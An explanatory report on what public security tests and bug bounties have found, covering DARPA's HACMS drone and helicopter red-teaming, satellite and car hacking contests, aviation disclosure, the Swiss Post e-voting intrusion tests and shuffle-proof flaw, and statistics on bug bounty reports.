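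In the first round the red team found serious flaws in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in mid-air, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Fisher and colleagues think the manufacturer probably cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control the drone than about keeping strangers out, a sensible safety decision that may have left it open to hijacking.

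The testers compromised the helicopter in less than an hour. Its weaknesses were configuration and memory errors involving third-party components, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The testers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere, Klein, Andronick and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune, according to *HACMS*, DARPA's history of the programme.

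The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, much of it in Ivory, a new programming language that rules out the memory errors attackers most often exploit. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The red team got another six weeks with the source code and could not break in.

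Boeing could not replace everything on the helicopter, so the second phase tested whether verified software could protect itself from unverified software on the same computer. The researchers divided the mission computer, which handles communications and flight plans, into two partitions. One held the critical code, and the other ran Linux, an ordinary operating system, with unverified camera software. Both partitions ran on top of seL4, a small verified operating-system kernel that controls which parts of memory each program can reach.

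This time DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights in the camera partition and asked whether they could get any further. After six weeks they had failed to leave the partition, disrupt the flight of either aircraft or break in from outside. In one test they attacked the quadcopter from its camera partition during flight and wrecked the vision software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

In the last big demonstration, in February 2017, a Little Bird helicopter flew a mission around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard who never touched the controls. During the programme's final flights, the testers attacked through an infected maintenance device and through camera software that they had supposedly corrupted before delivery. The first attack was meant to spread from the data logger and disable the camera, and the second to change the route to send the helicopter into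 forbidden airspace. Both attacks had worked against an earlier version but failed against the final one.

### What the proofs covered

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues estimate that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took eleven. The proof shows that the kernel always behaves as specified. Further proofs show that a program running on it cannot change data, or read another program's data, without permission. An attacker could still breach the camera software, because the proofs covered only what an intruder could do afterward.

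The proofs left much uncovered. An enemy could jam the radio link, and a program might leak information through the timing of its actions. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked and that nobody could guess the encryption key. The flight computer, which kept the helicopter stable, ran a commercial operating system without a proof. The team accepted this because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

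Assumptions like these sometimes fail. CompCert is a verified compiler that translates programs written in the part of the C language used by the aviation industry into instructions a processor can run. When the researcher John Regehr tested it and other compilers with random programs, he found bugs in CompCert too. They were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, both outside the proof. In six processor-years of testing, he found none of the errors in CompCert's verified middle section that he had found in the middle sections of every other compiler.

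DARPA's history claims that the HACMS system has never been successfully hacked. The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), praises an "unprecedented level of security" but also states plainly that vulnerabilities remained at the end. It sorts them into three groups:

- Some specifications did not match what people wanted. One aircraft broke its geofence, a limit that software enforces to keep it inside a set area. The testers could also make a ground vehicle hit obstacles, because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.
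- Communications had weaknesses. DARPA had put many aspects of communications security out of scope early in the programme.
- Users who weren't experts could misunderstand what a tool had verified and trust it too far.

Cofer and colleagues, who built the aircraft software, report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. The accounts are probably compatible, but only if a mistake in a specification doesn't count as a vulnerability in the code. Cofer and colleagues quote a more specific statement from the red team, which had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed in the final phase. That is a strong null result for the three kinds of flaw that the researchers had set out to eliminate.

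The geofence and braking errors matter more for safety. Fisher and colleagues describe the geofence software as proved correct, but a proof only shows that the code meets its specification, so it can't reveal a mistake in the specification. People found these errors by trying to make a vehicle do something it shouldn't. A vehicle that misjudges its braking distance could also crash without an attacker.

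In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to try to break into it. Air Force Magazine reported that nobody succeeded. Entrants could do whatever they liked to the camera software, including crashing it, but could not reach the flight commands from there. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, partly to comply with safety rules.

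This challenge adds little to the earlier tests. The published account omits how many people tried, how long they spent and what prize was offered. The code had been on the internet for years, so a serious entrant could have prepared, but it is unclear whether anyone did. A paid team had already failed despite having the source code, six weeks and administrator rights on board, which is much better evidence for the isolation between the partitions.

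### A satellite made for hackers

Roper had also wanted to open the ground control system of a working military satellite to testers. Hack-A-Sat, the contest that became famous, was safer. The Air Force and the Space Force ran it each year from 2020 to 2023, at first with simulated satellites on the ground. The fourth contest used Moonlighter, a real, toaster-sized satellite in orbit.

More than 700 teams entered the qualifying round in April 2023. Only five could compete in the final at DEF CON that August because the Moonlighter satellite would make a limited number of passes overhead during the event, according to Hack-A-Sat's *FAQ* (2023). The finalists worked on two challenges on the ground and seven in orbit. One challenge was to bypass the satellite's restrictions on photographing certain places. The Italian team mHACKeroni won $50,000, and the next two teams won $30,000 and $20,000,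 according to Breaking Defense's *Italian team wins Space Force’s first on-orbit Hack-A-Sat contest* (2023).

The organisers had planted the weaknesses on purpose, and teams scored by retrieving hidden strings of text, so the results are not findings about satellites in service. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped run the contest, says that Moonlighter was designed to be hacked and, for safety, has no propulsion. The contest measured the teams' skill and presumably trained people who may later test satellites in service. The organisers also published all the qualifying challenges with their solutions, and few tests of real equipment leave as full a public record.

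### Why civil aviation publishes so little

Munro points out in *Vulnerability disclosure in aviation* (2023) that United Airlines rewards researchers with air miles for finding flaws in its website and mobile apps, but not in its aircraft. People who want to examine avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, have to obtain the equipment themselves. Munro works for the security firm Pen Test Partners, which in 2019 brought DEF CON attendees equipment from scrap yards and second-hand dealers to practise on.

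Publishing a flaw is also harder in aviation than in ordinary software. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they announce it, and Munro's firm, which reports about 200 a year across all industries, normally does the same. He says this doesn't work for aircraft. A programmer may correct the code in a few days, but the new version must be certified before it flies, which can take a year or two. The delay is useful because a hasty repair could introduce a worse fault. Boeing, which discussed its process on a conference panel with Munro, first investigates whether a reported flaw could affect flight safety, and in rare cases the finding could ground a fleet.

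A responsible researcher may therefore have to keep quiet about a flaw for a long time. Meanwhile, outsiders can't tell whether a component has resisted every attack or has a flaw whose repair is awaiting approval.

Not all the silence has such a good reason. Munro reports that one organisation closed a report as a "product improvement", although the flaw could have let somebody tamper with safety-critical data shown to pilots. Another didn't reply. In a third case, an irritated engineer argued that the crew would notice the problem in a routine cross-check. Munro's colleagues, several of whom are pilots, used the airline procedures and regulations to show that he was wrong. Munro's firm sells security testing, so it has an interest in such stories. Still, the third case shows that the severity of an aviation flaw depends heavily on what the crew would do, so a tester who knows only software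 may overestimate or underestimate it.

### Making a drone fail without an attacker

Academics have run an open contest on flight safety itself since 2024. The UAV Testing Competition, for uncrewed aerial vehicles (drones), is held at workshops and conferences on software testing. Entrants submit programs that generate difficult flights for PX4-Avoidance, an open-source system that uses a drone's cameras to steer it around obstacles.

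Under the rules described in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), a test consists of a given mission and a set of box-shaped obstacles that must not overlap and must fit inside an area of 70 by 40 metres. A simulator flies the mission. The organisers score each entry on how close the drone comes to an obstacle and how much the tests differ from one another. The second score discourages entrants from submitting the same failure many times.

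This contest tests how a drone copes with a difficult place when it receives true information about it, and involves no hacking. Success is judged by distance, which leaves little room for dispute. In the 2025 contest, a flight counted as dangerous if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle at any moment, according to *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), which presents one of the entries.

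Computing time is the main constraint, since one realistic simulation can take several minutes. That entry first tries its obstacle layouts in a crude simulator that runs about ten times as fast, and uses the results to predict how close the drone will come to the obstacles. The crude simulator uses the same route planner as the full one, so it should be good at finding bad planning decisions. It may miss failures that depend on details it leaves out, such as how the drone handles in flight.

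Like the other contests, this one gives engineers examples of failure to study but doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Aviation regulators need that rate because they require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

### Protection instead of a prize

Aviation's main way of collecting reports about ordinary operations does not pay for them. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

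The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds the system, but NASA runs it, because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that cannot punish them. NASA's analysts remove the names, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

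The reward is limited protection from penalties. If the FAA later finds that a reporter broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will generally not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence. The protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the reporter sent the report within ten days. It does not cover crimes, accidents, or reporters with a recent earlier violation.

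Bounty hunters look for flaws that might cause harm one day, while people who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) describe something that went wrong on an ordinary working day, often because of fatigue, a confusing chart or a misheard instruction. These reports are also easier to publish, since an account of a misheard altitude helps other pilots and is of little use to an attacker.

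The reward also affects which mistakes people report. They have the strongest reason to report one when they think the FAA may already know about it, so errors that radar records are probably over-represented. NASA warns users of the database that the reports are voluntary and cannot be used to calculate how often a problem occurs.

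## What have open tests found in voting systems, vehicles and secure hardware?

Organisers can open voting systems, car parts and processors to outsiders more easily than aircraft, because they can hand over a copy that nobody depends on. Three such tests produced 16 minor findings in a Swiss voting system, ten serious ones in experimental processors, and 174 flaws in car equipment over three years. Much of the difference in totals comes from what each organiser let people examine and what it counted as a success.

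### Four weeks of attacks on a Swiss ballot box

Swiss cantons have run trials of internet voting since 2004. In 2018 Swiss Post, the national postal service, proposed a new system, built by the company Scytl, that could serve a canton's whole electorate. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues) reports that the previous version could serve at most half. The federal government and the cantons had already decided that any system of the new kind must undergo a public intrusion test, in which anyone could attack a working copy.

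The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. The Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), the official final report, reports a prize fund of CHF 150,000 and individual rewards of CHF 100 to CHF 50,000. The highest reward was for changing votes without detection, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. The security company SCRT registered the testers and assessed their reports.

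Eighty people sent 173 reports. SCRT confirmed 16, all of them departures from good security practice, and Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 in total, just over 1% of the fund. Nobody broke into the servers, changed a vote or found out how anyone had voted.

Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) claims that around 3,200 international IT experts attacked the system. According to the Chancellery, that is the number who registered (3,186, from 137 countries by their own account). Only 1,090 people or teams logged in, and 822 asked for the sample voting cards needed to cast a test vote. The Chancellery also thinks some of them were probably interested citizens rather than experts.

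Testers could attack Swiss Post's voting servers, but not the cantons' computers, the printers of the voting papers or the voters' own devices. The rules also banned overloading the service and tricking people with fake messages. In *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, a set of questions and answers, the Federal Chancellery admitted that some forbidden attacks were "linked to a relevant risk" but argued that there were better ways to control those risks. That may well be true, but because of these exclusions the null result covers only the servers.

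### A proof that accepts a false result

Swiss rules also required Swiss Post to publish the system's source code, which it did on 7 February so that testers could prepare. On 12 March, while the test was still running, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that an insider could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that nobody had tampered with them.

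The flaw was in the part of the system that separates votes from voters. Votes arrive encrypted, and several servers take turns shuffling and re-encrypting them so that nobody can match a decrypted vote to a person. A dishonest server could replace some of the votes, so each server must prove that it passed on exactly the votes it received, without revealing their new order.

The proof uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server fixes a value without showing it, and later opens the envelope to show that the value hasn't changed. In the simplest form, the server commits to a number *a* by picking a random number *r* and publishing

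C = Hʳ × Gᵃ

H and G are public numbers, and all the arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime. To open the commitment, the server reveals *r* and *a*. This is safe only if the server doesn't know how G and H are related. Suppose it knows a number *e* for which G = Hᵉ. Then C is simply H raised to the power *r* + *ea*, and the server can pretend that it committed to a different number *b* by revealing

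r′ = r + e(a − b)

in place of *r*. For example, if *r* is 5, *e* is 3 and *a* is 2, the total power is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. The server can claim that the envelope held a 3 by giving 2 as its random number, since 2 + 3 × 3 is also 11.

Cryptographers call such a secret a trapdoor. Swiss Post's code generated numbers like G by raising a fixed number to a random power, and anyone who kept those powers could work out the trapdoor from them. Security depended on the server erasing the powers, and no auditor could check that it had.

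Lewis, Pereira and Teague posted a worked example with four votes, in which prime numbers stand for the candidates. The votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 go into the shuffle and 2, 3, 3 and 7 come out, so candidate 3 wins instead of candidate 2. The system's software accepts the proof.

To do this, an attacker had to control one of the shuffling servers, which an ordinary hacker could not have done from home. One version of the attack also required the random numbers that voters' devices had used for encryption, and the other worked only if the election had particular settings. But the system was supposed to withstand dishonest insiders as long as at least one server-side component was uncompromised.

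The remedy was to generate the public numbers by a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat, so that nobody can hide a trapdoor in them. Scytl also had a formal security proof of the system. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it relied on the shuffle being sound, much as the HACMS proofs relied on correct specifications.

### Findings outside the contest

Lewis, Pereira and Teague worked outside the contest's terms. They never enrolled, and they downloaded an unofficial copy of the code and confirmed its authenticity with researchers who had official access. Official access came with a non-disclosure agreement that forbade publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after the last exchange with the owners about it. Haines and colleagues say they did contact the Chancellery and Swiss Post, and agreed with them when to go public.

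Thomas Haines, in Norway, and Rolf Haenni, in Bern, each independently found the same flaw. It was apparently not hard to find for a specialist who read that part of the code.

Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* linked the discovery to the intrusion test at the time. The Chancellery's final report takes the opposite view. It mentions three major flaws that researchers found in the published material, and rules all three outside the test because nobody had found them by attacking the running system. Swiss Post therefore reported two sets of results:

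| | Attacks on the running system | Study of the source code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports received | 173 | 84 |
| Accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical | 0 | 3 |

One of the three also affected the older system, which four cantons had used since 2016. Each voter gets a paper sheet by post with a secret code for every possible choice. If the system sends back the right code, it is supposed to have recorded the vote correctly. Haines and colleagues showed that malicious software on the voter's device could submit a nonsense vote and still get the right code back. Swiss Post said the invalid votes would have shown up at the count, and ruled out any manipulation of past votes.

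Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote of 19 May 2019, and the cantons did not use it in the October federal elections either. Lewis writes in *Evoting security research* that the Federal Council cited the disclosures when it delayed plans to make online voting a regular option. The Australian state of New South Wales, which used software from the same company, had to install an emergency patch during an election.

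The intrusion test may still deserve some of the credit, since the Federal Chancellery thinks the test's publicity brought more people to the code. Haines and colleagues credit the law that made public review compulsory. The two explanations can both be true, but only the law guaranteed that the code would be available to read. The Chancellery called the reports on the source code the most useful and suggested paying for such work in future.

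### The standing bounty

In 2021, Swiss Post published the code and documents of a redesigned voting system and opened a permanent bug bounty. Federal law now requires both, along with an examination by independent experts whom the government hires, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*. The bounty pays for flaws in the code, the specification and the cryptographic protocol, and offers up to €230,000 for undetected manipulation of votes.

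Swiss Post's *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system* lists five findings of high severity and none that were critical:

| Date | Who found it | What an attacker might have done | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | Thomas Haines | Gather information that helps to guess voters' codes and hide a changed vote | €7,500 |
| June 2021 | Pierrick Gaudry, Véronique Cortier and Alexandre Debant | Break the secrecy of several votes | €40,000 |
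| September 2021 | Ruben Santamarta | Tamper with the set-up of an election through an infected USB device | €15,000 |
| October 2021 | Swiss Post staff, after an analysis by Teague, Pereira and Haines | Invalidate a vote without the voter noticing | None |
| August 2023 | Florian Moser | Run a cryptographic command twice, though other safeguards prevented this | €10,000 |

All five findings concern the design or the code. Academics who had criticised the 2019 system contributed to two of them. The October 2021 finding earned no bounty because it came from the examination the government had commissioned.

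The number and subject of reports to Swiss Post's bug bounty programme have changed a good deal. *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) covers 18 reports. Eight of them concerned the cryptography or the source code and earned €27,250. *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) covers 103 reports, of which only five were about the source code. Swiss Post rejected 84 of the 103.

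Swiss Post has also repeated the intrusion test every summer since 2022. The table leaves out 2023.

| Year | Participation | Reports | Confirmed findings | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | About 3,400 people | 2 | 1 low | Not stated |
| 2024 | 6,923 IP addresses | 4 | 1 low | CHF 4,500 |
| 2025 | 2,600 IP addresses | 26 | None, though 16 reports counted as informative | €500 |
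| 2026 | 5,479 IP addresses | 85 | 1 high, 1 medium, 4 low | About CHF 38,000 |

The participation figures are weak evidence of effort because they count IP addresses, which identify connections rather than people, and presumably include anyone who glanced at the login page. Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post’s e-voting system* described the 6,923 addresses from 2024 as 7,000 ethical hackers.

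The jump in 2026 came after Swiss Post changed the rules and switched off the outermost layer of network protection for testers who had registered in advance, as its spokesman Dauner (2026) explained before the test in *Ensuring greater security*. Twenty selected people got this access. According to Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, the high-severity finding could have made the voting server unavailable but did not endanger the votes. He doesn't say whether any of the twenty found it. Participation also doubled that year, and Swiss Post offered an extra €3,000 for each of the first three confirmed findings, so the wider access is only one possible explanation for the jump.

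This is plausible, because a good firewall stops testers from finding out what would happen behind it. Orange Cyberdefense (2026), a security company, lists the firewall among the system's strengths. Its staff had the source code and spent 15 working days on the system that March. They saw no risk from an attacker at the voting website, with or without a voting card, but they found a weakness in the program that cantons use to set up an election. Santamarta's USB finding concerned the same program, which an attacker at the voting website would never see.

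### Processors that expect bad software

In 2017 DARPA, the agency behind HACMS, began a programme called SSITH that took another approach to flawed software. Attackers often exploit ordinary programming mistakes, such as a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory, and developers usually fix these one at a time. The SSITH teams designed processors to block whole classes of such attacks even if the mistakes stayed in the software.

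From July to October 2020, DARPA opened these designs to outsiders in a bounty called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). It ran the bounty with the Defense Digital Service and Synack, which had also organised the F-15 test. Testers accessed emulated versions of the processors through a commercial cloud. DARPA had installed software with known weaknesses for them to try to exploit despite the hardware's protection.

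DARPA announced the results in January 2021. More than 580 researchers had spent about 13,000 hours and produced ten valid findings, seven rated critical and three high. Most of the critical ones came from interactions between the hardware, the firmware and the operating system.

That is one valid finding per 1,300 hours, against one per 140 hours for the Air Force's maintenance database. The database testers could report any flaw in the software, whereas DARPA had planted flaws itself and was interested only in attacks that got past the hardware, so the difference does not show that the processors were nine times as secure. The low count suggests that the designs worked as intended against the classes of attack they targeted. It provides little evidence about other classes and none about physical tampering, because the testers had no physical chip.

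The researchers also spent less time searching for flaws than the total hours suggest. They averaged about 22 hours each, some of which must have gone on learning how an unfamiliar processor worked. A better measure of the protection would be the number of successful attacks by the same researchers on an ordinary processor running the same software, but DARPA's announced totals do not include that figure.

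The high share of critical findings has a similar explanation. Defeating the hardware protection usually gives a tester a lot of control, and the minor flaws found in most bounty reports didn't count.

### Chargers and dashboards

Pwn2Own Automotive has taken place in Tokyo every January since 2024. Its organiser is the Zero Day Initiative, a branch of the security company Trend Micro that buys reports of security flaws and passes them on to manufacturers. Entrants choose a device from a published list, prepare their attack in advance and get a few timed attempts to take control of the device in front of the judges. The attack must use flaws unknown to the manufacturer, which gives entrants a reason to hold flaws back until the event.

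| Year | Unique flaws | Total paid | Examples of targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 49 | $1,323,750 | Entertainment units, home chargers, a Tesla's modem and entertainment system |
| 2025 | 49 | $886,250 | Entertainment units and home chargers, including Tesla's |
| 2026 | 76 | $1,047,000 | Entertainment units, including Tesla's, and home and public chargers |

The average payment per flaw fell from about $27,000 to about $14,000. The mix of targets probably accounts for part of the drop, since attacks on the car itself earned some of the largest prizes in 2024.

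Most of the targets were chargers and entertainment units. None of the winning entries that the organisers announced in these three years braked or steered a car. The closest result came from another event, the general Pwn2Own contest in Vancouver in March 2024. The French company Synacktiv won $200,000 and a car for taking over a Tesla control unit and gaining access to the vehicle's CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands between components. Access to that network could be a step towards controlling the brakes, but the announcement included no claim that anyone had operated them.

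Entrants have practical reasons to prefer chargers. They can buy one, take it apart and practise for months, and it usually has a network connection to attack. A hijacked charger could conceivably be a hazard too, but entrants succeed by taking control of the device's software and don't have to show what harm could follow. The 174 flaws are therefore good evidence that these products were easy to break into, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a hacker can crash a car.

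### Access and the attacker's starting point

Access to source code was decisive in Switzerland, where anyone who registered could study it, but reading the code was not enough to win the 2019 contest. To demonstrate the shuffle flaw within the rules, a tester would first have had to break into a shuffling server, and nobody managed to break in at all. A dishonest administrator would already have had that access. The contest could therefore have run for years without a valid report of the system's most important flaw.

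The later Swiss bounty removed this obstacle by accepting reports that assume the attacker already controls part of the system. DARPA similarly installed weak software on its processors and gave the HACMS testers administrator rights on one partition. These arrangements let people test an inner layer of defence before anyone has defeated the outer one.

More access does not help much without people who have the right expertise. The researchers who found the worst flaws in the Swiss voting system were specialists in election cryptography, a field with few experts anywhere. Prize money could not give the 3,186 registrants that expertise, and most of them never sent a report.

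The current Swiss rules also exclude some attacks. Swiss Post added the source code of its printing software to the bounty in May 2025, but it still excludes infiltrating the print office, which the system's design treats as trustworthy. According to Haines and colleagues, a corrupt printing service working with malicious voting software could show voters the codes they expect, whatever vote the system had recorded. Repeated public tests of the voting website would not reveal this weakness.

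## How many reports are valid, serious and new?

Most reports that outsiders send to bug bounties do not describe a security flaw. Swiss Post rejected most of the reports to its voting bounty, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used internet software tool, confirmed about 15% of theirs. About one in six valid reports for two web browsers was a duplicate. Severity varies too much between organisers to give a typical figure. AI tools have recently changed the number and quality of reports. At curl, they first produced a very large number of false reports and then, from early 2026, more real bugs than the maintainers could comfortably handle.

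### From submission to confirmation

curl is a free program and code library for moving data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain copies of it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ran a bounty for it on HackerOne from April 2019 to January 2026. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happened to each report.

Only the reporter and seven experienced maintainers could see a report, and a maintainer usually replied within an hour. The team then spent between a few hours and several days checking the claims. It closed most reports quickly because they described no security problem, and it moved ordinary bugs to a public list. If a claim looked plausible, the maintainers questioned the reporter and ran any code supplied. After confirming a flaw, they agreed on its severity with the reporter and wrote a first fix.

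*curl bug-bounty stats*, a post on Daniel Stenberg's blog, gives a total of 477 reports to the curl project, of which 73 had been confirmed. The maintainers had less reason than most organisers to reject a report unfairly, because an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards and gave the project a fifth of the money for each accepted report.

*Hacking for good*, a study of HackerOne's records by Sridhar and Ng, states that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many testers as private ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. Ng worked at HackerOne. The large peer-reviewed datasets contain only valid reports, so they are little help in checking such figures, and the evidence on invalid reports comes mostly from the organisers.

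### How serious the valid reports are

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers valid security reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Walshe and Simpson earlier examined the 3,000 reports that HackerOne programmes had most recently made public. The table shows the share of reports at each severity, excluding browser reports without a severity grade.

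| Severity | HackerOne | Chromium | Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 8.5% | 1.8% | 25.8% |
| High | 19.6% | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 32.5% | 21.0% |
| Low | 28.8% | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| None | 9.6% | – | – |

These columns are hard to compare. The browser figures include flaws that Google's and Mozilla's own staff found, and the two companies may define the grades differently. Grading can also change over time within one programme. Firefox had 391 critical reports in 2012 and none in 2021, while the number graded high barely changed, from 123 to 128. Firefox may have become safer, Mozilla may have started using the "critical" grade more strictly, or both.

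The HackerOne column has a different weakness, because organisers choose which reports to make public. It still shows that pay rises steeply with severity, from an average of $225 for a low-severity finding to $7,924 for a critical one.

### When two people find the same flaw

Atefi and colleagues counted 25,358 valid reports for Chromium from September 2008 to September 2022, and 6,066 for Firefox from January 2012 to September 2022. They traced each duplicate to the original report and removed repeats by the same person. They also separated outsiders from staff by checking email addresses, comments and public websites. Duplicates made up 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox ones.

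A duplicate report usually earns its finder nothing, but it helps researchers judge how hard the flaw was to find. If two people found it independently, it was probably not very hard. Atefi and colleagues therefore used the rate of rediscovery to estimate difficulty. They compared flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, with flaws in development releases, which mainly testers use.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
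| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws that somebody found again | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until repair | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In Chromium, people rediscovered flaws in stable releases twice as often, but those releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and each flaw stayed open about 6.5 times as long. If the flaws were equally hard to find, one would expect that much more searching to far more than double the rate. In Firefox, the stable releases had a lower rate of rediscovery despite having more reporters, although their flaws also stayed open for less time.

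Atefi and colleagues conclude that people find and fix many of the easy flaws during development, so those left in stable releases are harder. The inference is reasonable, but they drew it by considering the three rows together, without fitting a model that adjusts for the number of searchers and the time available.

They also measured how the chance of rediscovery changes over time. For each day after a flaw's first report, they took the flaws that nobody had yet repaired and calculated the share that somebody rediscovered on that day. For Chromium, the result roughly follows

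0.01 × t⁻⁰·⁷

where *t* is the number of days since the first report. The chance is about 1% on the first day and about 0.1% on the thirtieth. One explanation is that a limited pool of easy flaws attracts several finders at about the same time, while the rest can stay hidden for years. New code may also draw several people to the same place at once, which would produce a similar curve. (Researchers can use duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain unfound, but only with further assumptions.)

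Rediscovery matters because the next person to find a flaw may be an attacker. A repair prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw before the owner's staff or another honest tester did. Suppose one flaw could do $1 million of damage and there is a 20% chance that an attacker would find it first, while another could do $5 million but the chance is 1%. Repairing the first prevents an expected loss of $200,000 and repairing the second only $50,000, even though a severity scale would rank the second higher. Repairing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no harm and can even cause some, because the published patch shows attackers where the flaw was before every user has installed it.

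### What outsiders find and what attackers use

Outsiders and staff tended to report different flaws in Chromium and Firefox, which suggests that hiring more staff would not fully replace outsiders. In Chromium, the most common problem in internal reports, at about a third of the total, was code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Outsiders most often reported code that uses memory it has already released. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the same kind of memory error, but in different places. Mozilla's staff found more flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript, and outsiders found more in the code that handles the structure of web pages.

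Outsiders also concentrated on the versions that people use. Of the outside reports on Chromium that Atefi and colleagues could assign to a release, 79% concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of the internal ones. The differences between the two groups were all statistically significant, although with thousands of reports even a trivial difference would be. The differences in releases and error types are large enough to matter in practice.

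The comparison with real attackers is much weaker, because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All 37 Chromium flaws were in stable releases, as one would expect, since attackers target ordinary users. About 71% were of high severity, against 45% of the outside reports. XPConnect, the Firefox component with the most exploited flaws, was fairly rare among outside reports.

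The most commonly exploited error in both browsers was the misuse of memory limits. Outsiders also report this error in large numbers, which is encouraging for the bounty programmes. But 55 cases are too few to establish small differences, and the list omits attacks that nobody noticed.

### What a programme can expect in a year

Walshe and Simpson collected data on 212 HackerOne programmes and 99 Bugcrowd programmes around the end of 2018. The average programme received 156 valid reports a year and paid about $84,000 a year, or about $540 per valid report. For comparison, Walshe and Simpson estimated that a London company would spend about $65,000 to recruit one software engineer and pay them for the first year.

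This sum makes bounties look cheaper than they are because, as Sridhar and Ng point out, it leaves out the platform's subscription, the cost of managing the programme and the staff time spent reading reports. If a programme confirms only 15% of the reports it receives, staff must read nearly seven for each one confirmed.

Programmes also vary widely around these averages. The internet company Oath had received more than 5,000 valid reports and was paying almost $1 million a year. The delivery company Postmates paid for 75 flaws in the first week of its programme. The median programme in Sridhar and Ng's sample got four valid reports a month, less than a third of the average that Walshe and Simpson give. The samples differ, but a few very busy programmes probably account for much of the gap.

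### Age, scope and pay

Sridhar and Ng had access to private programmes that earlier researchers could not see. They used monthly records from August 2014 to January 2020 for programmes that started as private, paid cash and bought HackerOne's management service. Together, these programmes had received more than 50,000 valid reports.

Programmes received fewer valid reports as they grew older. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th percentile, a large drop when the median is four. This estimate comes from a model that compares each programme with its own past. Without that comparison, the estimated effect of age is much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because all programmes age as time passes, the estimate could also include changes that affected the whole platform.

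Walshe and Simpson, by contrast, had plotted the reports of six programmes over time and found a fairly constant rate, in most cases after an initial burst. The sample is small, and an active company keeps writing new code with new flaws and may also add systems to the scope.

A wider scope should slow the decline because it gives testers new code to search. Sridhar and Ng suggest this but could not test it because their model has no measure of scope. Swiss Post's 2026 results are consistent with the idea but don't confirm it.

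The number of valid reports rose only slightly with pay. The estimated elasticity at the median was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% rise in the average bounty goes with 1% to 2% more valid reports. In the model, a 10% rise adds about 0.075 reports a month to the median of four.

It is tempting to read this as cause and effect, because Sridhar and Ng use a method designed for causal questions. Their difficulty was that causes can run both ways. Slow repairs may discourage testers, for example, but a flood of reports also slows repairs. The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it. They used two:

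- For the number of new programmes joining HackerOne, they used the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the previous nine months. News of breaches might push companies to start a bounty.
- For the time a programme takes to resolve reports, they used the same programme's figure from three months earlier.

Neither instrument is related to pay. The model also omits the severity of the findings, which partly determines the average bounty. Sridhar and Ng think this omission makes testers look less sensitive to money than they are. The elasticity is therefore best read as an adjusted correlation. Even the fullest version of the model explains only about 39% of the variation in the number of reports.

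### A few people find much of it

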